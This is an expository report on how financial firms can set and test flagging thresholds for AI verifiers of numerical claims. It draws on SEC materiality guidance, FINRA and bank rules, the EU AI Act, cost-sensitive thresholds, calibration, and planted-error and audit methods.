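Small verifiers do worst on errors within a few percent of the true value, but errors that small can still be material. Some companies and auditors have used a rule of thumb that an error under 5% is immaterial. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the agency's staff describe a company whose errors add up to a 4% overstatement of net income. Management and the auditor call this immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff answer that the 5% rule can be a first step in the analysis but not a substitute for it.

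An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable investor. Materiality depends on both the size of the error and what it hides. The table gives four of the circumstances the staff list, with a made-up example of each.

| What the error does | True figure | Figure in the text | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a change in a trend | Revenue of $4.20 billion, after $4.25 billion the year before | $4.30 billion | 2.4% |
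| Hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | Earnings of $0.99 a share, against a forecast of $1.00 | $1.01 | 2.0% |
| Turns a loss into a profit | Expenses of $4,202 million on revenue of $4,200 million | $4,198 million | 0.1% |
| Hides a breach of a loan agreement | Debt of 3.03 times earnings, with a limit of 3.00 | 2.97 times | 2.0% |

A checker with the 0.5% tolerance that Guo and colleagues use for calculated figures would pass the wrong expenses total. A firm could apply a tighter tolerance to any figure close to a forecast, a contractual limit or the previous year's value.

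The staff also distinguish estimates from figures that a company can measure precisely. A deviation that is trivial in an estimate of future legal costs may be material in accounts payable. The staff want companies to consider errors separately and together, and they warn that one error does not necessarily cancel out another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates expenses by the same amount.

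The bulletin sets out staff views on companies' financial statements and is not a binding rule. It is still in use, and Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) describes SEC officials stressing its non-numerical factors 25 years after publication. The bulletin does not directly govern a bank's summary of another company's filing, but its test of materiality is in substance the one courts use under the federal securities laws, so it is a sensible guide to which small errors a verifier most needs to catch.

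Even immaterial errors can break the law when they are in a company's own records. The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to maintain adequate internal accounting controls and to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. SEC staff write that insignificant errors from the normal running of a system generally do not breach this standard, and that companies need not spend heavily to fix small mistakes. But when a correction costs little and causes little delay, they think leaving the error in place is unlikely to be reasonable. With a verifier, many corrections cost little, so a company that confirms a flagged error and leaves it in its records would have trouble defending that choice.

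### What regulators expect of brokers and banks

FINRA applies its existing rules to generative AI, as it does to any other technology. According to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA suggests that firms test these tools for accuracy, log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people review the output. It also says that a firm relying on generative AI in its supervisory system may need policies that cover the model's reliability. A verifier could easily be used this way, and a vendor's benchmark score would then be a poor substitute for the firm's own tests. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) also interprets the report to mean that firms should make sure their oversight of AI covers fair and balanced communications with customers.

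By the time FINRA published its next report in December 2026, a quarter of member firms had told it that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA now warns that agents working with little human involvement can compound hallucinated errors. An agent that retrieves the wrong revenue figure may use it in a margin, a forecast and a recommendation before anyone reads the result, so missing an error at the first step does more harm than missing one in the finished text.

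Banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (the risk of harm from wrong or misused models). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises the new version in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

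These definitions leave it unclear whether the guidance covers a small verifier. It covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and a support score is arguably one. But it excludes generative models, and most small verifiers are fine-tuned versions of those. It also excludes the program that recalculates a gross margin. A bank still has to manage the risk of tools the guidance excludes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations for risk management still apply to generative AI, and the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use it. A bank that tested its verifier as if the guidance applied would probably have little to change later.

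### The EU AI Act

Guo and colleagues assume an August 2026 deadline under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. August 2, 2026 is still the Act's general date of application, but a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the change, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

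Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include checking financial documents. The financial uses it lists are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. A verifier that compares a summary of an annual report with the filing does neither. Assessing a company's credit is not covered either, because the wording refers to "natural persons".

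A verifier could still fall under the high-risk rules as part of a larger product. According to *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the law firm William Fry's summary of European Commission guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. So if a lender built number checking into a system that also scored consumers' credit applications, the whole system would probably be covered. The AI Act exempts some other financial uses, including calculating banks' capital requirements, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. For an ordinary check on summaries of filings, the Act gives little reason to choose one recall target over another.

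### Surveys of errors that got through

Firms have little reason to publicise their own mistakes, so much of the evidence on how often errors get through comes from surveys. The most detailed is by Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations and surveyed its own users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

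The article's headline goes further than the data. The respondents were individuals, not firms, and errors that reached only an internal decision-maker also counted. Many respondents were guessing, since 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed". Randall's wording doesn't make clear whether that is 46% of all respondents or 46% of the 62%, which would be about 29% of all respondents. The share who were more certain that an error had got through is therefore either 16% or about a third. Macabacus also benefits commercially from concern about unchecked AI work. Still, the guesses show that many users don't trust their own checks to reveal a missed error.

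O'Bannon (2026), in *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors*, reports a lower figure: a quarter of executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached external audiences. This figure isn't directly comparable to the first, because it counts only errors that reached outside readers. Both figures measure how many people report or suspect at least one error. To estimate its own losses, a firm would need the share of documents that contained an error, which neither source gives.

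Compliance teams that don't check their AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). This is a correlation, and there are other possible explanations for it. Firms with weak controls may both skip checks and incur fines for unrelated reasons, and a team busy with an investigation may have less time for checking. The ratio also leaves out how likely a fine is, since a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% would both triple the risk. The result is consistent with checks preventing fines, but it doesn't show how much a missed number would cost a firm.

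### The case for treating misses as worse

Sharma and colleagues write only that missing an error can be "as costly" as misclassifying a claim. There are good reasons to think a miss is usually worse when people outside the firm will rely on the text.

A reviewer who receives a false alarm can open the filing, find the figure and clear the flag, perhaps in five minutes. The time lost is limited, and the firm knows about it. A missed error raises no flag, so it may not come to light until months later, after someone has acted on the wrong figure. The client or investor bears much of the loss, so the firm that set the flagging threshold has too little incentive to prevent missed errors.

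Reviewers see false alarms and complain about them every day, but most misses go unnoticed, so nobody complains about them. A firm that adjusts its verifier only in response to complaints will therefore keep reducing the number of flags and see no sign that more errors are getting through.

Some of the time spent on false alarms may not be extra time. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer could clear six flags in 30 minutes. A verifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about five flags in a report with 40 numerical claims if 10% of those claims were wrong. The flags would then guide checking that people already do, provided the reviewer also keeps looking at the claims that passed.

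### The case for limiting false alarms

That argument depends on reviewers reading every flag with equal care. People tend to pay less attention to alarms after finding that most are false, an effect called alarm fatigue. A verifier with higher recall can therefore lead to fewer corrections if it also raises more false alarms.

The table compares the 80% verifier with a second verifier. The second has the miss and false-alarm rates of Sharma and colleagues' tuned model on FinDVer, using the more favourable reading of that model's scores. Each verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The review time and the reviewer's success rates are assumptions.

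| | Example verifier | FISCAL's rates on FinDVer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 80 | 93 |
| False alarms | 45 | 374 |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | 10 hours | 39 hours |
| Errors corrected if the reviewer recognises 95% of those flagged | 76 | 88 |
| Errors corrected if the reviewer recognises only 75% | 60 | 70 |

If the reviewer checks both lists equally carefully, the second verifier leads to more corrections. But a reviewer who recognises 95% of the errors in the first verifier's short list and 75% of those in the second's long list would correct 76 errors with the first and only 70 with the second. The second verifier is better only if the reviewer recognises at least 82% of the errors it flags when four out of five flags are false.

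An alert does not guarantee that anyone will look at it promptly. Among the failings in firms' monitoring for market manipulation, FINRA lists late reviews of alerts, too few resources for reviewing them, and alert thresholds that are too low or too high to identify meaningful activity. FINRA does not attribute the late reviews to false alarms, and monitoring trades is different from checking text. Unread flags could also create a legal problem, because a firm would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about an error if its system had logged a flag before publication.

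Reviewing flags also delays publication, and a research note about quarterly results may be worth much less if it arrives two hours after competitors' notes. The second verifier would flag about 19 claims in the 40-claim report, and reviewing them would take more than an hour and a half. Under that pressure, analysts might publish without using the checker, which would then catch no errors regardless of its recall.

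If a system automatically rewrites the claims it flags, a false alarm can also lead it to replace a correct figure with a wrong one. For example, where the text correctly gives the revenue a company originally reported, the system could substitute the restated amount, and the reader would have no reason to suspect a change.

Guo and colleagues go further than most who take this side and call some loss of recall acceptable for compliance work. Their comparison of the small verifier with GPT-4o allows a rough estimate of the cost of avoiding that loss. At 25,000 queries a day, GPT-4o would cost about $1,100 a day more and lower the miss rate by 5.7 percentage points. Their test answers averaged about four claims each, so 25,000 queries would produce about 100,000 claims. If 2% of those were unsupported, GPT-4o would catch about 114 more errors a day, at just under $10 each. If 10% were unsupported,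 each additional error caught would cost about $2. GPT-4o's precision was also slightly higher, so the extra recall would not bring many more false alarms.

Ten dollars seems a low price for keeping an error out of a client report, so cost alone does not justify the loss of recall. A firm has a better reason to accept that loss if it cannot send its documents to an outside service, or if its staff will check every important figure against the filing anyway.

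### When each side is right

Misses deserve more weight when the text goes to outsiders without another careful check, when a small error could cross one of the thresholds in the SEC staff's list, and when reviewers have time to read every flag. False alarms matter more when a later check is likely to catch the errors, when there are more flags than reviewers can read, or when the system changes text without human approval.

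A firm may use the same verifier differently depending on these conditions. A company has weeks to prepare a 10-K, so even 39 hours of review for 1,000 claims may be reasonable. A bank that produces hundreds of internal summaries a day can't review flags at that rate for all of them. It could flag only the least supported claims in drafts and check a summary more strictly when someone wants to use it in a client report. For urgent research notes, the firm could resolve every flag on the headline figures before publication and remove any other flagged claim that nobody has time to check.

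The right threshold depends on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. A firm can estimate that ratio without a precise dollar value for either by asking the people responsible for each document how many false alarms they would clear to prevent one error from reaching its readers. If the answer is 50 for a client report and 3 for an internal draft, the two need different thresholds.

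## Setting the threshold

If a firm knows roughly how many reviews it is willing to do to stop one error, it can calculate a threshold from that number. The calculation is short, but it assumes that support scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't.

### Weighing a review against a miss

Suppose a claim has a support score of s, so the chance that it is unsupported is 1 − s. Reviewing a flag costs r, and letting an error through costs L. If the verifier flags the claim, the firm pays r whether or not the claim is wrong. If the verifier passes it, the expected loss is (1 − s) × L. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

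(1 − s) × L > r, or equivalently s < 1 − r/L

The threshold is therefore 1 − r/L.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If a reviewer catches a share h of flagged errors, flagging prevents an expected loss of only (1 − s) × h × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − r/(hL).

| L/r | Threshold if reviewers catch every flagged error | If they catch 75% | If they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
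| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 51 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.980 |

The ratios of 4 and 51 correspond to the internal draft and the client report discussed earlier, where staff would clear 3 and 50 false alarms, respectively, to stop one error. Each ratio also counts the review that catches the error. Since h tends to fall as the list of flags grows, a firm should estimate h at the number of flags its threshold produces.

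The rule is a special case of a result by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan assigns a cost to each of the four outcomes and picks the verdict with the lower expected cost. In the terms used here, the verifier should flag a claim when its chance of being wrong is at least

(false alarm − correct pass) / (false alarm − correct pass + miss − caught error)

where each name stands for the cost of that outcome. A false alarm and a caught error both cost r, a correct pass costs nothing and a miss costs L, so the fraction reduces to r/L.

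Elkan also describes a mistake in the costs assigned in a widely used set of German credit data. Refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. It is easy to make the same mistake here by counting review time for false alarms but not for caught errors.

A high threshold means most flags near it will be false alarms. At a ratio of 100, the verifier flags even a claim that has only a 2% chance of being wrong. That can still be the right decision, just as a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

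### Checking that the scores are probabilities

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often claims are supported. For example, 95% of claims that score about 0.95 should be supported. If a group of claims scores 0.99 but only 95% are supported, the rule passes the whole group at a ratio of 51, although each claim carries an expected loss worth about two and a half reviews.

A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, one method was second best of six at ranking answers, but where it predicted a 5% to 20% chance of hallucination, the actual rate was 39% to 69%.

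To test calibration, a firm can label a sample of its own claims, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share supported. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share supported − average score|

Suppose 800 claims have an average score of 0.98 and 96% of them are supported, while another 200 have an average score of 0.70 and 80% are supported. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The smaller gap is more dangerous because the high-scoring group contains 32 errors, twice the 16 expected from its scores.

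*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that ECE depends on the number of groups and can be deceptively low when most answers are correct. If 97% of claims are supported, a verifier that gives every claim 0.97 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. It is therefore better to look at the groups near the intended threshold than at the average alone.

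*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports such a comparison for Jev, a cheap commercial verifier that returns a probability and no text. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the collection behind MiniCheck's tests, Jev's ECE was 0.099. Claims that scored around 0.05 were supported 29% of the time, which leads to false alarms. Scores between 0.92 and 0.98 were somewhat too high, which leads to misses when errors are costly. Jev also assigned complete certainty to 10 wrong verdicts.

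Less is known about the calibration of the financial verifiers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally assessed it. Sharma and colleagues call their scores "directly interpretable", but they report only precision, recall, F1 and accuracy, which do not test that claim.

### Correcting the scores

Platt scaling is a simple correction. It fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled claims and replaces each score with

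new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, which makes scores more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never decrease as the score rises. It is more flexible but can follow chance patterns in a small sample.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling lowered a verifier's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060 on 484 held-out items, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.088. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted each correction to 1,000 labelled examples. On one task, judging emotional intensity in text, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of one type of score from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.626 to 0.047. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.049, and temperature scaling to only 0.175. Neither study concerns financial claims, and none of these corrections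 improves how well a verifier ranks claims.

A different base rate also distorts the scores. Half the claims in FISCAL's data are unsupported, while in a real report the share may be 3%. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds that a claim is unsupported by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Moving from 50% to 3% multiplies the odds by 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, so a claim that scored 0.50 on the balanced data has a 97% chance of being supported.

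| L/r | Threshold on corrected scores | Same threshold on scores calibrated to balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

A firm that applied a threshold of 0.99 directly to the balanced scores would flag far more claims than its costs justify. The usual default of 0.50 would be right if a miss cost as much as 33 reviews. The formula assumes that real errors and good claims differ from those in the balanced data only in their proportions. Synthetic errors may not resemble real ones, so it is safer to recalibrate on real claims at their real base rate, which also makes the formula unnecessary.

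A firm has to repeat this work whenever it changes the verifier. *FinVerBench* recommends a new evaluation even when only the access route or the reasoning setting changes.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled claims

If the scores rank claims well but are poor probabilities, the firm can choose the threshold by trial. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe this as empirical thresholding:

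1. Label a sample of claims with the mix of documents and errors expected in use.
2. At each possible threshold, count the misses and the flags.
3. Calculate misses × L + flags × r.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest total, then measure its performance on claims that played no part in the choice.

If the sample contains extra errors to save labelling time, the counts need reweighting to the real base rate.

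A threshold chosen on a small sample is unstable. To decide when Jev's confidence was low enough to send a claim to a larger model, do Rosario and Atef chose a threshold 1,000 times, each time using a different part of their 495 claims. The procedure picked a confidence of 0.80 in 669 runs and the highest available setting in 253. The lower threshold sent 17% of claims to the larger model, and the higher one sent 65%. Choosing the threshold and scoring it on the same claims also inflated balanced accuracy from 74.1% to 75.8%.

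A firm with a fixed recall target can set the threshold using only labelled errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) does this with about 600 hallucinated examples for each dataset. With 100 labelled errors and a target of 90%, a firm would sort the errors by support score, take the 91st lowest score as the threshold, and flag every claim that scores no higher. On average, this catches at least 90% of new errors, provided they resemble the labelled ones. This method does not limit false alarms, so a weak verifier could meet the target by flagging most of the report.

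### What F1 and F-beta assume

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, when scores are calibrated, this means flagging a claim if its chance of being wrong is at least half the best achievable F1.

If the best F1 is 80%, the cut-off is a 40% chance of error, which makes one miss count as much as 2.5 reviews. If errors become rarer and the best F1 drops to 50%, the cut-off falls to 25% and a miss counts as much as 4 reviews, even though the readers and the harm are the same. Lipton and colleagues also show that a verifier that can't distinguish correct claims from wrong ones gets its highest expected F1 by flagging every claim.

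F-beta is a version of F1 that can give more weight to recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × caught errors / ((1 + β²) × caught errors + β² × misses + false alarms)

With β = 1 it is F1, and β = 2 is a common choice when misses matter more. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, derived the costs behind it. If F is the best achievable score, maximising F-beta treats a miss as costing 1 + β² − F and a false alarm as costing F. In the terms used here,

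L/r = (1 + β²) / F

When the best F2 score is 80%, maximizing F2 therefore weights one miss as heavily as 6.25 reviews. Matching the client report's ratio of 51 would require a β of about 6.3. Stating the ratio and comparing total costs is simpler.

When the ratio L/r is uncertain, a firm can compare verifiers over a range of thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that papers at major machine learning conferences mostly report results at one threshold or for a fixed number of top-ranked cases. They favour measures that cover many thresholds, including a version of the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) limited to a plausible range. A firm that estimates L/r at between 20 and 100 would look only at thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99.

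### An example with 2,000 claims

The error rates calculated earlier for the FISCAL data can show how the choice of verifier depends on L/r. Suppose a firm checks 2,000 claims, of which 3%, or 60, are unsupported.

| | Tuned 7-billion-parameter verifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 53 | 48 |
| Misses | 7 | 12 |
| Flags | 344 | 77 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 63% |

Before rounding, the small verifier misses 4.7 fewer errors and raises 268 more flags. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 57 reviews. Comparing both verifiers with no checking and with a full manual check gives these ranges, assuming that reviewers correct every error they see and ignoring the cost of running the models:

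| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | No check |
| 1.6 to 57 | GPT-4o |
| 57 to 237 | Small verifier |
| Above 237 | A person reviews every claim |

The client report's ratio of 51 is just below the boundary of 57, so GPT-4o is the better choice. The boundary depends on the base rate, dropping to about 17 if 10% of claims are unsupported. It also depends on reviewers handling the longer list well. At the recognition rates used earlier, 95% for a short list and 75% for a long one, reviewers correct 46 errors with GPT-4o and 40 with the small verifier, so the small verifier is worse at any ratio.

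The error rates come from synthetic errors, and GPT-4o is an old model, so these boundaries should not guide a purchase today. Sharma and colleagues also give results at only one threshold per model. A lower threshold might remove many of the small verifier's false alarms while adding a few more misses. A buyer should ask for the scores on individual claims to repeat the calculation at every threshold.

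### How misses add up over a document

A miss rate that sounds low for one claim can be high for a report. If 3% of claims are unsupported and the verifier misses 10% of those, 0.3% of all claims are errors that get through. If errors are independent, the chance that a report with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^n

For 40 claims this is about 11%, even if reviewers correct every flagged error.

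| Miss rate | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 26% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 6% | 21% | 70% |
| 10% | 3% | 11% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6% |

To keep 99% of 40-claim reports free of errors, the verifier could miss only about 0.8% of the errors. None of the small verifiers discussed here comes close to that rate on every kind of error.

Errors are not fully independent, because a model that misreads revenue may also get the margin and growth rate wrong. For the same total number of errors, this clustering means fewer reports contain errors, but each affected report contains more of them.

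Guo and colleagues found that errors build up similarly when a system corrects claims automatically. Their system introduced a new error in 4.1% of answers where it rewrote one claim, 7.9% where it rewrote two and 14.3% where it rewrote three or more. The last two figures have wide margins of error, but they are close to what we would expect if each rewrite introduced errors independently. A firm that lets the system rewrite flagged claims should count these new errors among the downsides of flagging a claim.

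### Sending uncertain claims to a larger model

A firm can use two thresholds instead of one. The small verifier flags claims that score below the lower threshold, passes those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model.

Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification, simulated this with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The combined row gives the average score over many choices of cut-off, each tested on claims not used to choose it.

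| | Balanced accuracy | Misses | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Combined, about 30% sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The combination matched Astra's balanced accuracy at a third of the cost. It missed more errors, but this difference is only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and was also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from Astra alone, so the saving came from using Astra less rather than from choosing the right claims for it.

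For a financial firm, that saving is small. At a 3% base rate, 1,000 claims contain 30 errors, and the combination would miss about 1.5 more of them than Astra alone while saving $6. The firm would save $4 for each extra error missed, which is less than most firms would pay for a single review. A middle band makes more sense when the larger model is slow or runs on the firm's own limited hardware.

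The band should also surround the firm's threshold, which is 0.98 with a ratio of 51. Do Rosario and Atef centred theirs on 0.5, and at their most common setting Jev alone decided any claim that scored 0.80 or more. Even with a band around 0.98, an error that the small verifier scores at 0.999 never reaches the larger model.

### Different thresholds for different claims

With calibrated scores, a claim type with a high error rate doesn't need its own threshold, because the scores already reflect the higher risk. Separate thresholds are useful when a miss does more harm for one type than for another, or when the scores are accurate for one type but not another. Elkan gives the example of card fraud, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment. In a report, the firm might use a ratio of 100 for headline revenue and earnings, and 10 for background figures.

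The same reasoning applies to the strict tolerance rules described earlier. Suppose 20 of the 60 errors in the 2,000-claim example were within 5% of the truth. At the rates Guo and colleagues report, applying the rules to every claim would catch about 3.5 more errors than their verifier alone, with roughly 47 reviews for each additional error caught. That workload is a reason to use the rules only for figures where a small error could be material.

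Each extra threshold needs its own labelled errors. At a 3% base rate, finding 100 errors means checking about 3,300 claims, so most firms can probably support at most two or three groups of claims, each with its own threshold. A program can assign claims to these groups using a list of headline items.

### Working to a fixed review budget

A firm with limited staff can review a fixed share of claims, starting with the lowest scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on questions about company filings, using signals from the models that wrote the answers instead of a separate verifier. Qwen3-8B got about 30% of the answers wrong. Reviewing the 20% of answers that the model itself rated least likely to be true caught 37% of the errors. Ranking the answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, caught 45%. A perfect ranking would have caught about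 66%, because more answers were wrong than were reviewed.

Many of the remaining errors were confident ones. About 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong even though they were the same in all eight attempts. Within the 20% budget, the model's own judgement caught 23% of these and the probe caught 40%. The probe works only on models a firm runs itself, and Wang found that it needs retraining for each new task.

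A fixed budget keeps the workload predictable, but a draft with many errors gets no more review than a draft with few. The budget also implies a value for L/r. If the scores are calibrated and the last claim reviewed has a score of 0.90, the firm is acting as if a missed error costs 10 times as much as a review. If the firm believes the ratio is 51, the unreviewed claims that score between 0.90 and 0.98 are worth checking too, and the budget is too small.

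## Measuring misses in use and organising human review

Reviewers open the claims a verifier flags but rarely look at those it passes. To find out how many errors the verifier misses, a firm therefore has to plant errors and count how many are flagged, or check a sample of the passed claims.

### What the FinGround pilot counted

Guo and colleagues tried their system, FinGround, for four weeks with 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one financial firm. The analysts made 1,847 queries about 43 filings and reported 27 misses. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3.8%.

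However, 27 is 1.5% of 1,847. A rate of 3.8% implies a denominator of about 711, which the paper does not identify. It could be the number of wrong claims, with 684 caught and 27 missed. At about four claims per answer, just under 10% of claims would then have been wrong, which is plausible. But the paper also says the system rewrites part of its answer for about 38% of queries. That would be about 702 queries in the pilot, and 27 out of 702 is also 3.8%. If that is the denominator, the figure is not a miss rate in the usual sense.

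The count includes only the misses that analysts noticed. On test data, the same verifier missed 9.8% of errors. If it caught 684 errors in the pilot and missed errors at that rate, it missed about 74, of which analysts noticed roughly a third. The errors in the pilot may also have been easier to catch than those in the test data. Guo and colleagues describe the results as qualitative signals from an uncontrolled pilot, which seems right.

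The small number of misses also limits comparisons within the pilot. The miss rate was higher on poorly scanned or unusually formatted filings (5.2% against 3.1%), but those rates represent only about 12 and 15 misses, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Planting known errors

A firm can take correct claims from its own summaries, change the figures, and run the altered summaries through the whole system. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is

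(1 − m)^n

If a verifier misses 5% of errors like those planted, its chance of catching all 60 planted errors is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Catching all 60 therefore supports a miss rate under 5% for such errors, with 95% confidence. In general, if a verifier catches all n planted errors, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n.

If the verifier misses some of the planted errors, the firm needs a larger test to support the same statement:

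| Misses in the test | Planted errors needed for "under 10%" | For "under 5%" | For "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The firm should choose the number of errors before the test. If it keeps adding errors until the result looks good, these confidence levels no longer hold.

Good verifiers often fail small tests. A verifier with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors in a test, but a 63% chance of missing no more than 3 out of 153. A test with 200 errors is a reasonable size for estimating the miss rate instead of applying a pass mark. If the verifier misses 16 of them, the miss rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13%.

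He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, describe a way to produce realistic errors. Financial experts wrote examples of mistakes they had seen in real documents, and GPT-4o inserted similar ones into new documents. GPT-4o then checked whether each error suited its context, and five experts reviewed the rest. The researchers also limited the number of errors per document, which averaged 4.2, compared with 3.7 in a sample of real documents. A firm could use the same method with examples from its own log of past corrections.

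Planted figures need the same rounding as real ones, because odd decimals made many errors in *FinVerBench* easy to spot. Rounding can also undo a small change. Raising $4.2 billion by 0.5% gives $4.221 billion, which rounds back to $4.2 billion, so the claim is still correct. The smallest visible change to that figure is $0.1 billion, or 2.4%. To test smaller errors, the firm needs figures with more digits, such as $4,203 million changed to $4,224 million.

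The test also needs enough errors of each type. For wrong periods and line items, the tester can copy a real number from the next column or row. For changed values, it helps to group errors by size, such as under 2%, 2% to 5%, and above 5%. Overall recall depends heavily on the mix of error types. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of changed digits and 70% of wrong line items. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 82.5%. If nine out of ten real errors are wrong line items and the rest are changed digits, recall in use is only 72.5%.

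Testing the verifier on planted errors shows how well it catches those kinds of mistake, but not how often the summariser makes them or whether it makes other kinds that the test left out.

### Auditing claims that passed

An audit measures misses using real errors. The firm draws a random sample of claims that the verifier passed, and an auditor checks each one against the filing. The auditor should search the filing independently, because the verifier may have used the wrong passage.

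Suppose the verifier passed 10,000 claims in a month, 30 of which (0.3%) were wrong, and reviewers confirmed another 270 errors among its flags. The true miss rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. A random sample of 1,000 passed claims would contain about three errors. If the auditor finds three, the 95% interval for the error rate among passed claims runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. That means 6 to 87 misses in the month, and a miss rate of 2% to 24%.

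Even if an audit of 1,000 claims found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%, which still allows 30 misses and a miss rate of 10%. At five minutes per claim, the audit would take 83 hours. It is therefore a good way to put an upper limit on the number of errors reaching readers and to find unexpected kinds of error, but a poor way to measure recall.

The sample should cover many documents, because errors cluster. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, evidence contradicted 1.77% of the claims in memos by Codex, an AI agent. Of the 360 memos, 37% contained at least one of these errors and 25 had six or more. If the errors had been spread at random, about two thirds of the memos would have contained at least one. An auditor who read 20 whole memos could easily get an unusually good or bad batch.

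Auditors can also check more of the claims that seem risky, such as calculated figures or claims that scored just above the threshold. The results then need weighting. The memo study took 500 claims that its checker had verified, used a simple number screen to pick out 22 for closer inspection, and drew 120 at random from the other 478. Suppose 4 of the 22 and 1 of the 120 were wrong. The estimated error rate is

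(4 + 478 × 1/120) / 500 = 1.6%

Simply combining the two groups would give 5 out of 142, or 3.5%. The study's results are unknown because the paper has placeholders where the numbers should be. It does report that reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 claims that the checker had refuted, but this doesn't measure what the checker missed.

### People miss rare errors too

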